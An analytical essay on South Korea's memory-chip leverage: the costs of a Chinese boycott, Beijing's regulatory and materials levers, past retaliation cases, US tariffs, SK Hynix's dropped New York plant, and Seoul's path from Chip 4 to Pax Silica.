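Suppose a company earns *R* from Chinese customers, loses all of them, and resells a fraction *s* of the chips elsewhere at a discount *d*. It then loses *R* × (1 − *s*(1 − *d*)) in revenue. The table applies this formula to SK Hynix's 32.5 trillion won of Chinese revenue in the first half of 2026. The resale rates and discounts are illustrative.

| Market | Resold | Discount | Revenue lost | Share of all revenue |
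|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 90% | 10% | 6.2 trillion won | 5% |
| Glut | 40% | 30% | 23.4 trillion won | 18% |

The 2026 market has been much closer to the first row. Samsung ran its memory lines at full capacity from January to September, and in July one of its executives expected the gap between supply and demand to widen, according to Fortune (2026). Prices of some products have since begun to weaken. Memory is a cyclical business, so the same Chinese boycott could cost several times as much two years from now as it would today.

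Buyers can also switch suppliers, because ordinary DRAM follows common standards. If Chinese companies bought from Micron or Taiwan's Nanya instead of Korean suppliers, some of Micron's and Nanya's existing customers would turn to Samsung and SK Hynix. A Chinese boycott would lower demand for Korean memory in the long run only if Chinese buyers used less memory or Chinese factories made more of it.

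A Chinese boycott of memory chips would quickly hurt Korean shareholders and tax revenue, but it would hurt small businesses outside the chip industry less than a boycott of tourism or cars would. Samsung and SK Hynix produced about 81 percent of the growth in listed companies' operating profits in the first three quarters of 2026. But for every 100 won of AI-related exports, other Korean industries gain only 18.2 won of added value, compared with an average of 34.0 won for the country's five main export industries, according to the Bank of Korea figures in Pan.

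The Bank of Korea is more concerned about American demand than about a Chinese boycott. Its November study lists risks including cuts in investment by large American technology companies, falling memory prices, stoppages at overseas production sites and shortages of equipment and materials, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). A downturn in American data-centre construction would hurt SK Hynix's largest source of revenue and make the company more vulnerable to Beijing by leaving it fewer other buyers.

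### Regulators, materials and technology controls

Beijing can reduce Korean sales without ordering a boycott, for example through a price-fixing case. China's market regulator began investigating Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for price-fixing in 2018, when DRAM was expensive. In November of that year, an official said investigators had found extensive evidence, but the regulator announced no penalty. It would have an easy pretext for a new case today, since Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270 percent above the 2025 average.

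The regulator also has more specific leverage over SK Hynix. When it approved the company's purchase of Intel's NAND business in December 2021, it required SK Hynix to keep supplying the Chinese market on fair and non-discriminatory terms. If SK Hynix promised to supply a coalition first in a shortage while that condition was in force, the regulator could treat the promise as a breach.

Chinese limits on material exports could be more dangerous, because they would affect the fabs in Korea as well as sales in China. Korean chipmakers now depend more on foreign inputs. Domestic suppliers' share of the industry's intermediate goods fell from 54.5 percent in 2020 to 40.8 percent in 2024, according to Pan. China dominates the mining and refining of several metals that fabs use, including tungsten, which memory makers deposit as wiring inside their chips. Beijing has required export licences for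 a range of tungsten products since February 2025.

In October 2025 China's commerce ministry showed that it could aim such controls at memory. Under new rules on rare earths, metals used in magnets and polishing compounds, it would review case by case any exports for making memory chips with 256 or more layers. The threshold covered Samsung's V9 flash but not its V8. HBM has far fewer layers and was not affected. In November 2025 Beijing suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with Washington.

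A licensing system lets Chinese officials slow deliveries without announcing a ban, and they could approve materials for Xi'an while holding back the same materials from fabs in Korea. But a long stoppage would also hurt Chinese manufacturers, because Korean fabs supply much of China's memory, and both companies would look for suppliers elsewhere. Stocks of materials would give them time to do so, but replacing a qualified chemical at short notice is no easier than replacing a machine.

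China is also extending its controls on technology. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft catalogue that would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict another 26. It covers some memory-chip design, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The comment period ended on 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, exporters have to register transfers and foreign licences of the listed technologies, but products made with them are generally exempt (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

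The catalogue would matter to Korea mainly in 3D NAND flash. The Chinese maker YMTC is strong in bonding separate wafers together, and the Korean press reported in 2025 that Samsung had licensed some of YMTC's patents for a future generation of flash. If the final rules covered such licences, Beijing could delay Samsung's next product or demand something in return for approval. Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries might also need permission to send certain design work back to Korea. Neither problem would affect today's HBM. The ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

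### THAAD, Micron and Hanwha Ocean

The best-known case of Chinese retaliation against South Korea began in July 2016, when Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system. China objected that the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory. Beijing never announced sanctions, but Chinese inspectors closed most of the roughly 100 supermarkets run in China by Lotte, the Korean conglomerate that had provided land for the site, citing fire-safety violations. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. Hyundai's car sales in China fell by about a third, partly because Chinese rivals were improving.

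China's retaliation did not extend to chips. Korea's total exports to China rose by about 14 percent in 2017, and memory led the increase. Chinese consumers could easily do without Korean supermarkets and holidays in Korea, but China had no DRAM maker in volume production at the time, and its electronics factories needed Korean memory.

Seoul and Beijing repaired relations in October 2017. Seoul kept the original THAAD battery but said it was not considering more, would not join an American missile-defence network and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. Beijing obtained these assurances without restricting Korea's most important export. For a coalition, they are the most worrying part of the episode because they concerned future cooperation with the United States.

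In 2023 China targeted an American memory maker, Micron. China's internet regulator announced a security review of the company in March, and in May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The Financial Times had reported in April that Washington had asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to make up for Micron's lost sales in China if Beijing imposed a ban. After the May decision, a Korean vice minister said it was up to the companies how to respond.

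The request came when Samsung and SK Hynix were making heavy losses in a memory glut and had large stocks to sell. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, and listed Samsung and SK Hynix, along with YMTC and CXMT, among the companies that had benefited from Micron's exclusion. This does not prove that the Korean companies set out to replace Micron, since Chinese demand was growing and buyers needed another source.

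Beijing could exclude Micron because China could still buy memory from two Korean suppliers. If Korea had firmly refused to replace the banned American memory, the ban would have hurt China more. Members of a coalition could agree not to take sales that another member loses to such a ban, and Korea would have good reason to ask that the agreement also bind Micron. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because distributors resell memory and companies can describe almost any new order as ordinary growth.

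China's sanctions on Hanwha Ocean, a Korean shipbuilder, are the closest precedent for what Korea might face for joining an American technology project. Hanwha had bought a shipyard in Philadelphia and become a leading partner in the US effort to revive American shipbuilding. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry banned Chinese organisations and individuals from doing business with five of Hanwha's American subsidiaries, accusing them of helping a US investigation of China's shipping industry. The following month, China suspended the ban for a year as part of the same truce that suspended the rare-earth rules.

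The immediate damage was small, since the five units did little business with China. The ministry did not extend the ban to the parent company or its factory in Shandong, which makes ship sections. But Beijing had shown that it would punish a Korean company for taking part in American industrial policy, and that it could do so with little harm to itself. It might treat a Korean company's AI venture in the United States the same way. Beijing also gives up less by suspending a ban than by repealing it, because it can threaten to let the ban return.

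In these three cases, China chose targets that it could replace or that mattered little to its own economy. This pattern makes a ban on all Korean memory look unlikely for now, although three cases are not many and the rare-earth rules show that Beijing will accept greater losses in a major dispute with Washington. A narrower measure seems more plausible, such as keeping Samsung's drives out of government data centres while phone makers go on buying its DRAM.

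### How long China will need Korean memory

China's need for Korean memory is the main deterrent to a boycott, and it is still strong. CXMT had 9.5 percent of worldwide DRAM revenue, or roughly $15 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Kwon. Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong came to $24.4 billion in August alone. CXMT would not have to replace all of those exports, since they include flash and chips that leave China again inside finished products, but it could not come close to filling the gap this year. A shortage of ordinary memory would also slow the AI data centres that Beijing wants to build, whatever accelerators they use.

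Kim Yang-paeng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a government research institute, told Kwon that Chinese self-sufficiency is advancing quickly but does not seriously threaten Korean exports, because demand keeps growing. Industry sources added that CXMT and YMTC are busy serving their home market. This is more reassuring about competition outside China than about retaliation, because Beijing would need the two companies to replace Korean suppliers within China.

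CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung and SK Hynix together had 63 percent. If both sell 24.6 percent of their DRAM in China, as SK Hynix's overall revenue suggests, those sales make up about 15 percent of the world market. At its recent pace of six points a year, CXMT would need until early 2029 to gain enough share to replace those sales. If the two companies sell 35 percent of their DRAM in China, it would need until early 2030.

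This is a rough estimate. CXMT may slow down because it cannot buy EUV lithography machines, and Chinese demand may grow faster than its output. It could also speed up, since high prices have given it a lot of money to invest and it has begun mass production on a newer DRAM process. Its struggles with HBM matter little here, because China already has to do without Korean HBM. Beijing could also act before CXMT can replace everything, starting with the products that Chinese companies make well.

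Growth in Chinese memory production would hurt Korea even if Beijing never retaliated. In a separate analysis of 26 November, the Bank of Korea modelled delayed AI investment, weaker financial conditions and more Chinese memory together. Memory prices in this scenario are 15 percent below the bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51 percent below it in 2028 (Hong, 2026, *Bank of Korea sees growth above 3 percent even in a combined chip shock*). Economic growth in 2028 falls from 3.0 to 2.1 percent. Exports stay near $900 billion that year, so the bank does not expect a collapse.

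Such a slump would make Chinese retaliation less harmful to China and more harmful to Korea. Chinese buyers would have more domestic memory chips to choose from, while Samsung and SK Hynix would have trouble finding other buyers for the chips China refused. A Korean government that joined an AI project during the shortage of 2026 or 2027 could have to defend that decision in a much weaker market in 2028.

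## When market dominance becomes bargaining power

By about 2030, China may be able to replace much of the Korean memory it buys, but American AI companies have no replacement for Korean HBM today. Whether Seoul can therefore demand major concessions for joining a coalition depends on its bargaining power, meaning its ability to change another party's decision. Market share doesn't measure that ability, only each seller's portion of sales in a given quarter.

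### From market share to leverage

A threat to stop deliveries works only if the buyer cannot soon switch to another supplier and believes the seller would carry out the threat. The seller must also be able to withstand the consequences of withholding, including any retaliation, and someone must have both the authority to stop deliveries and a reason to do so.

Suppose a stoppage would cost the buyer *L*, meeting the seller's demand would cost *D*, and the buyer thinks refusing would lead to a stoppage with probability *p*. Giving in makes sense only if *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. A large market share raises *L*, but *p* can still be close to zero.

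Import figures give a rough idea of *L* for the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, puts American imports of computer processing units at $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $72 billion a quarter. If all these machines needed HBM, losing Korea's 82 percent of the supply for three months would cut imports by about $59 billion. The true loss would be smaller, because many servers contain no HBM and deliveries would resume later. Even at $59 billion, a government that put the chance of a stoppage at 1 percent would expect to lose only $590 million, and should refuse any demand that would cost it more.

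### Whether Korea could withhold HBM

Korea meets the first condition. The day after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association asked, "To change suppliers, Nvidia needs alternatives. But where are those alternatives?" (Moon, 2026, *Huang's exit could give Korean HBM makers more leverage*). He expected Korean suppliers to do well even if Nvidia lost ground, since any rival would also need their HBM. Moon cites an LS Securities estimate that Nvidia's share of HBM demand will fall from 66 percent in 2025 to 57 percent in 2026.

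A wider choice of customers strengthens SK Hynix's position with Nvidia but does little for Seoul's position with Washington, because the other large buyers of HBM, such as AMD, Broadcom and Google, are also American. The main unmet demand outside the United States is in China, and American law forbids selling HBM there.

The direct cost of withholding HBM would be lower than the product's fame suggests. Bernstein's estimates imply that SK Hynix earned about $6.8 billion from HBM in the second quarter of 2026. That was only roughly one-seventh of its revenue, because ordinary DRAM had become expensive. The company could use some of the idle wafers to make ordinary DRAM and sell it at a good price. American retaliation would be much more costly, because American customers provide almost two-thirds of SK Hynix's revenue and its fabs need American tools.

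Washington also seems to have little reason to believe such a threat, because President Lee Jae Myung has built his AI policy on the promise of reliable supply. In San Francisco in July 2026, he said Korea wanted to be "an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain" and a reliable partner (Yi 2026, *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*). A single stoppage would ruin Korea's reputation for reliability and give every customer a reason to pay for new factories elsewhere.

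Korea has faced this kind of bargaining power as a buyer. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that Korean chip and display makers bought mainly from Japanese companies. Korean fabs kept running while the Korean government paid for domestic substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its suppliers had lost some of their Korean business.

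People who discuss "Korea's leverage" overlook the last condition most often. Samsung and SK Hynix own the HBM and decide who gets it, while the Korean government negotiates with Washington. The government could in principle require licences for HBM exports, but there is no sign that it has considered using them against the United States. The companies have no reason to give up sales for a diplomatic aim, and SK Hynix has also answered to American investors since its shares began trading on Nasdaq in July 2026.

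SK Hynix and Seoul also want different things. SK Hynix wants tools for its Chinese plants and low duties on chips. Seoul has to think about car exports, jobs at home and North Korea, and might well accept a worse deal for memory in return for a better one for cars. When Beijing restricted Micron in 2023, Seoul let the companies decide how to respond. A coalition that negotiates only with the government could get a promise about memory chips that belong to the companies.

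Offers are more believable than threats because the party making an offer does not have to harm itself to keep its word. The companies can offer new factories or early delivery in a shortage, and the government can offer money and stricter enforcement against leaks. Nearly all the real bargaining between Korea and the United States since 2025 has been over such offers.

### What Washington can do in return

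The United States has more ways to pressure Korea than Korea has to pressure the United States, though using some of them would be very costly.

| American measure | Effect on Korea | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold tools, parts and servicing from fabs in Korea | Could eventually stop HBM production | Very high, since AI companies would lose most of their HBM |
| Withhold chip-design software | Delays future products | High, but spread over several years |
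| Refuse tools for plants in China | Blocks upgrades there | Low as long as existing lines keep running |
| Impose tariffs on chips | Reduces sales or profits | High in a shortage, when American buyers would pay much of the duty |
| Reduce military protection | Threatens national security | High, since it would weaken the American position in Asia |

Engineers need software to lay out the circuits of every new memory generation, and most of it comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence.

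Cutting off the fabs in Korea would be about as self-defeating for Washington as an HBM embargo would be for Seoul, so the two governments bargain over smaller things. Washington has the advantage there because it can delay a licence with almost no harm to itself. Korea has no way to pressure the United States with so little harm to itself, and its closest option is slowing its investment.

South Korea provides the United States with nothing comparable to American military protection. The two governments' joint statement of November 2025, which Newspim, a Korean news agency, published in full, combines trade with defence. Korea said it would buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and set out $33 billion in support for US forces in Korea. The United States approved Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to help find fuel for them. The submarines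 will take many years to build, so Seoul will need American cooperation long after the present memory shortage ends.

### The $350 billion pledge

The statement was part of an October 2025 trade deal in which South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Washington agreed to lower its tariff on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent. The Korea Daily's *Trump and Lee Clash Over $350B in U.S.-South Korea Trade Deal* reports that the two presidents had described an earlier outline of the deal very differently. Trump said the United States would own and control the investments, that he would choose them, and that Americans would get 90 percent of the profits. Lee said the money would help Korean companies enter the American market, with $150 billion set aside for shipbuilding.

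The other $200 billion is cash. Korea feared that sending it all at once would weaken the won, and Washington agreed to instalments of no more than $20 billion a year, according to the Taipei Times (2025). This was a real concession, but Korea will take at least ten years to pay, and both presidents will have left office by then. The maximum annual instalment is somewhat more than the two Korean companies earned from HBM in the third quarter of 2026.

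The deal did little to settle the tariff question. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the country-by-country tariffs that the deal had lowered. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) penalise foreign practices it finds unreasonable. According to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026), USTR announced tariffs in July of up to 12.5 percent on Korean and other goods over forced labour in supply chains. On 25 November it proposed adding up to 2.5 points for excess manufacturing capacity, which would bring Korea back to 15 percent. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

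Seoul has said it will defend the 15 percent ceiling and keep its industrial policies (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). USTR has warned that the rate could rise to 25 percent if consultations fail or Korea does not keep its commitments, so the ceiling Korea got for its $350 billion is not guaranteed.

USTR also treats Korea's position in memory as part of the offence. It says that two Korean companies have more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market and 51 percent of NAND sales, and attributes this to state support. It criticises tax breaks, help with power and water, and a government target of $200 billion in chip exports by 2030, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Seoul replies that companies invest in response to demand. The memory shortage supports Seoul's position, since an industry with too much capacity could hardly raise its prices several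 times over in a year. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, a CSIS analysis, Gundermann (2026) argues that the proposed tariffs would also hinder American efforts to reduce excess capacity worldwide.

### What Korean memory pays at the border

The proposed tariff would not apply to memory chips. USTR excludes semiconductors because they fall under a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds (Ahn 2026, *Chips and cars named for overcapacity but left out of this tariff*).

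In January 2026, Trump issued a proclamation under Section 232 that sets out a two-phase plan for chips. The first phase is a 25 percent duty on what the proclamation calls a very narrow category of chips. Hsiao describes these as advanced logic chips and adds that imports for American data centres are exempt. The duty does not apply to memory sold separately or to HBM attached to an accelerator for an American data centre.

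The second phase could be much broader. A review that might end the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). A 25 percent tariff on all $143.2 billion of processing units imported in the first half of the year would have cost importers about $36 billion. The American cloud companies building the country's AI capacity would have paid most of that. This makes a full tariff on AI hardware unlikely, at least during the shortage.

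A tariff on memory chips alone would largely miss HBM, because most stacks go to Taiwan for packaging and reach the United States inside finished servers. It would fall mainly on ordinary DRAM and storage drives. To put real pressure on Korean HBM makers, Washington would have to tax the memory inside servers, and American companies would have no other supplier.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariffs and that others should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). The 2025 deal gives Korea some protection by promising it chip tariffs no less favourable than those its competitors face. This guarantees Korea equal treatment but not an exemption (Stan, *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, 2026).

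Taiwan is the obvious competitor. Under its January 2026 deal with the United States, a Taiwanese company building fabs there may import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction. TSMC has since raised its American investment to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). If Washington offered Korea the same formula, Korean memory would not currently benefit, because neither Samsung nor SK Hynix is building memory fabs in the United States.

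### Korean plants in the United States

Samsung has a plant in Austin, Texas, and is building another in nearby Taylor, but both are for logic chips. SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a $4 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that will package HBM and include a research line. It plans to begin mass production there in the second half of 2029, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026).

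The Indiana plant will bring some stacking to the United States but will not make DRAM wafers, so it will depend on Korean fabs for its dies. A war or a long power failure in Korea would stop the plant within months. Production will start after Trump's term ends in January 2029, which limits how much his administration can gain from it.

American officials want Samsung and SK to invest more in the United States. *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (Lee, 2026) described earlier pressure in July, shortly after the companies had announced a large investment package at home. On 4 December, after a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC in Arizona, Trump said companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. A 300 percent duty would quadruple the price of an imported chip. During a memory shortage, that threat is much less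 believable than a 25 percent tariff, but a company planning a ten-year investment can't ignore it altogether.

### Solidigm's offer

The clearest test of bargaining power so far came in the autumn of 2026, when SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, offered to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. The total could reach $100 billion over time. In return, Solidigm wanted Washington to let SK Hynix install more American tools in Dalian.

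The tools were for a building called Mod B. SK Hynix completed it in 2023 but never fully equipped it because the memory market had collapsed, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). The company argued that filling an empty clean room was different from building a new factory. It also said it needed more advanced production in Dalian to stay competitive and earn the money for New York.

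This last argument is open to doubt. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, notes that SK Hynix had record earnings but also large investment needs in Korea. Yet in late October the company pledged to return $75 billion to shareholders, so it could probably have found $45 billion over several years without Dalian's profits. The link between the two projects looks at least partly like a bargaining position.

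In late August, Solidigm's co-chief executive Richard Chin met Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that both officials seemed excited about the investment. By early November, Solidigm had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times and written several drafts of its licence applications with their help, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. But Kessler still opposed the expansion, and the Treasury, whose waiver SK Hynix also needed, was waiting for Commerce to decide.

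Solidigm was also short of time. A federal tax credit for chip plants covers 35 percent of qualifying investment, but only for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. If all $45 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth almost $16 billion. Washington could therefore make the New York project much less attractive by delaying its decision past the deadline.

Meanwhile, money became harder to raise. On 23 October SK Hynix suspended its review of a stock-market listing for Solidigm, citing market conditions. The listing was one way to pay for the American plants, but South Korean authorities had raised concerns that it could harm SK Hynix's shareholders, so Seoul was not simply backing the company against Washington.

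The political climate also made the talks difficult, since few officials would have wanted to defend sending American chip tools to a plant in China.

With the Dalian licences still undecided, Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December that it was dropping its plans there and ended its option to lease the land, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). Anthony Picente, the county executive, said that Solidigm "just couldn't get everything they needed in place", mentioning the missing licences and the expiring credit. The governor's office blamed the Trump administration for not clearing a path, and local officials lost a project that could have brought several thousand jobs, as Gorbman (2026) reports in *Solidigm won't build chip plant Near Utica*. Solidigm says it is looking at sites around the world.

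One of Reuters' sources said that the slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed, according to The Korea Times. New plants are much less attractive when prices are falling, and SK Hynix might have withdrawn or delayed the project even with its licences.

The outcome still shows the limits of Korean leverage. An offer of $45 billion did not get a quick decision on one building, even though the president was demanding exactly this kind of investment, partly because nobody on the American side could accept the offer alone. But Washington did not get the factories it wanted either, and SK Hynix showed that it could walk away.

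This does not show that Korea has no leverage through HBM. The negotiation was about NAND and investment, and there is no report that SK Hynix mentioned HBM deliveries. Washington knew that refusing the licences would not reduce American AI companies' HBM supply. If SK Hynix had made HBM deliveries conditional on the licences, Washington would have had more to lose, but the company would have been threatening its best customers over a plant worth far less to it than their orders.

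### Whether Washington was right to refuse

James Jungbok Lee sees the Dalian dispute as an example of a wider problem. Washington wants foreign companies to build chip plants in the United States and also wants to keep advanced chipmaking technology from China. Lee argues that its policies impose heavy commercial costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs, above all the Korean ones, because so many of their plants are in China.

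China's state-run Global Times used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, saying that Washington was leaving South Korea to bear much of the cost. Lee acknowledges that Beijing has its own motives, but he thinks the criticism raises a fair question about American policy.

The security case for refusing the tools is still serious. Chinese chipmakers cannot legally buy these American machines. Once they were in Dalian, local engineers would learn to run them, and Beijing could seize them in a crisis. More production there would also increase China's supply of modern storage for its data centres, including military ones, and give SK Hynix more to lose if Beijing threatened the plant. An exception in return for investment would have encouraged other companies to seek one.

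Some of these concerns are weaker for Dalian than they would be for a leading plant. Even after the upgrade, Dalian's chips would have fewer layers than YMTC's most advanced ones, so China would probably learn little from the process itself. The risk comes mainly from the machines and grows with their number and quality.

On balance, refusing to equip a new building in China was defensible, but it was wrong to let more than three months pass without giving an answer. A clear refusal in September would have protected the tools just as well and given Solidigm time to seek other financing for the New York project before the tax credit expired. Lee's argument is more convincing as a criticism of this uncertainty than as a case for more tools in Dalian. A Korean government considering a joint AI project will reasonably wonder whether the officials who welcome it can deliver what they promise.

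### The agreements in San Francisco

Korean companies did much better when they negotiated with American companies over AI chips. During Lee Jae Myung's visit to San Francisco in July 2026, they announced partnerships worth $950 billion in total, though some of the agreements are much firmer than others.

| Partners | Announced value | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SK Group with Nvidia and others | $750 billion over five years, more than $500 billion of it with Nvidia | "Long-term agreements" to supply chips |
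| Samsung and Broadcom | $200 billion through 2030 | Memorandum of understanding |
| SK Hynix and Microsoft | No separate figure | Letter of intent on data centres, memorandum on chips |
| Naver with Nvidia and Brookfield | $10 billion | Investment agreement and infrastructure partnership |

The SK and Samsung figures alone add up to $950 billion. Samsung's $200 billion is an intention, because it comes from a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what both sides hope to do and doesn't oblige anyone to buy. SK's supply agreements are probably firmer, but Yi gives no minimum quantities, prices or penalties for them. SK's $750 billion may also include the arrangement with Microsoft, which Ahn describes as a letter of intent and a memorandum.

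SK Hynix's sales to American customers were already running at $110 billion to $130 billion a year in early 2026, depending on the exchange rate, so SK's total of $150 billion a year is less extraordinary than it sounds. The Nvidia part, at more than $100 billion a year, is harder to explain because it is over three times what SK Hynix now earns from all its HBM. Some of it covers cooperation on data centres, but the rest would require very rapid growth, high prices or large sales of other memory. If prices fell as far as they do in the Bank of Korea's pessimistic scenario for 2028, contracts without fixed prices would bring in much less.

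Binding contracts would give SK Hynix steadier income and its customers a safer supply. They would also weaken Seoul's bargaining position, because it could not offer others the stacks that SK Hynix had already promised to Nvidia. A coalition that wanted priority for its own project might find most of the HBM committed until 2031. It would then have to buy accelerators from Nvidia like everyone else, or persuade American companies to give up their place in the queue, which is a matter for Washington more than for Seoul.

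## From hesitation over Chip 4 to signing Pax Silica

SK Hynix's supply agreements tie Korean memory to American customers more closely than anything the Korean government has signed. Since 2022 Seoul has dealt with two US-led groups on chips. It hesitated for months before even agreeing to attend a meeting of the first, Chip 4, but it was a founding signatory of the second, Pax Silica. Neither group has required much of Korea so far, although the change looks like a big move towards the United States.

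### Attending, signing and taking on duties

A government that attends a meeting commits only to listening, and it can skip the next one. Signing a political declaration goes further, because the government publicly endorses the group's aims and may lose its partners' trust if it acts against them. No court can enforce the declaration, though. Binding duties come from a treaty, contract or law that sets out who must do what, by when, and what happens if they fail.

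South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly to approve treaties that concern security or impose heavy costs. A binding promise about memory chips might well need such approval, but neither Chip 4 nor Pax Silica has needed it.

### The Chip 4 proposal

In March 2022 the Korean press reported that Washington had proposed a chip alliance with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. An unnamed industry source said Seoul did not find the idea "fully acceptable", according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested billions of dollars in Chinese plants and feared Beijing would retaliate. Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners* dates the proposal to 2021, so American officials had probably been sounding out the other governments before the Korean press reports.

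The four governments would secure chip supplies and coordinate their policies, subsidies and research. Sujai Shivakumar of CSIS said at the time that the group was partly meant to slow China's chip development.

Beijing openly asked South Korea to stay out of Chip 4. The state-run Global Times warned that it would be commercial suicide for Korea to cut itself off from the Chinese market. In August 2022 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged his Korean counterpart to keep supply chains open and resist outside interference. Beijing did not specify a punishment, but Korean companies remembered its retaliation over the THAAD missile-defence system.

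They also had a lot to lose. Mainland China and Hong Kong bought 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2021, Kim reports in *Why Beijing won't retaliate against Seoul for 'Chip 4'*. China bought about 48 percent of South Korea's $70 billion in memory exports, or roughly $34 billion.

Yoon Suk Yeol, who had become president in May 2022 promising closer ties with Washington, decided that Korea would attend a preliminary meeting. His officials confirmed this in early August and played down the meeting as working-level. They said the group was not meant to exclude any country and promised to keep cooperating with Beijing on chips. They also planned to argue that American companies needed the Chinese market too.

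Kyung Kye-hyun, who ran Samsung's chip business, told the Financial Times that Seoul should "seek understanding from China first and then negotiate with the U.S." He said Samsung was looking for a solution that would benefit everyone and did not want to exploit the conflict between the two powers. Seoul had already announced that it would attend, so Samsung, which owned the largest Korean plant in China, was publicly asking for a different policy.

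### Reasons for and against joining

The Financial Times described South Korea as the most hesitant of the four, according to Jeong's summary in *Concerns Over China's Retaliation and International Conflicts Hinder US-Led CHIPS Act*. Fear of China was one reason. Some Koreans also suspected that Washington would use the group to help Intel and Micron. Samsung was competing fiercely with TSMC for orders to make advanced processors, and joint research might have forced these rivals to share trade secrets. Tom's Hardware adds that Samsung and SK Hynix did not know whether they could use jointly developed technology in their Chinese fabs.

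Taiwan's membership was a separate problem. Beijing claims Taiwan as a province and objects when other governments treat it as a state. South Korea has had no official relations with Taipei since 1992, and Japan has had none since 1972. Both hesitated to join a government-level group that officially included Taiwan. Beijing could have treated membership as a step towards recognising the island, however modest the group's work on chips.

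Japan had other doubts. It wanted to limit the group's scope if Korea joined, because the two countries had not settled their 2019 dispute over exports of chipmaking chemicals. Sanae Takaichi, then a cabinet minister, said that economic security measures should not hinder industry or innovation. Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron also sold a lot of equipment to China. Taiwanese chipmakers bought many of their raw materials there and did not want an alliance to stop them.

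Korea's main reason to attend was that the other three might set rules for its most important industry without it. An American official told the Financial Times that the Koreans did not want to be left out and that the group could hardly move forward without them. Hu (2024), in *Cross-Strait Tensions*, suggests a commercial motive too. Samsung hoped to win TSMC's customers if a crisis over Taiwan interrupted production there, and Chip 4 would help present Korea as the safe alternative.

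Korean officials also doubted that Beijing would retaliate. One told Kim that doing so would make no sense, because American sanctions had already left China with a serious chip problem and it needed Samsung and SK Hynix more than before. China imported about $350 billion of chips in 2021.

### What Chip 4 did

Washington had hoped to hold the preliminary meeting by the end of August 2022, but officials met by video in late September. Before the meeting, a senior Korean official said that Seoul had committed only to attending. More senior officials from the four governments held another video meeting in February 2023 and discussed how to make chip supplies more resilient. There is no sign that the group ever agreed on a common export rule or on what each member should do in a shortage.

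Meanwhile, Washington was getting much of what it wanted without Korea's consent. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 limited how far companies that took American subsidies could expand or upgrade their plants in China for ten years. In October, BIS restricted American equipment for advanced chip plants there, including Korean ones. Seoul had worried that joining Chip 4 would endanger its companies' plants in China, but the restrictions that held those plants back came from American domestic law and would have applied whether or not Korea joined.

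### Whether attending cost Korea chip exports

Hu argues that South Korea suffered economically for its decision to attend a Chip 4 meeting. Its chip exports to China fell for 15 consecutive months after Seoul announced the decision in August 2022, which Hu takes as a sign of seriously strained economic relations.

The timing of the export decline fits the memory downturn as well as it fits a Chinese boycott. South Korea's chip stockpiles were 53.4 percent higher in May 2022 than a year earlier, the biggest increase in more than four years. Demand was therefore weakening at least three months before Seoul's announcement. Chip buyers also usually order well ahead, so a boycott that began in August would have taken time to show up in the export figures.

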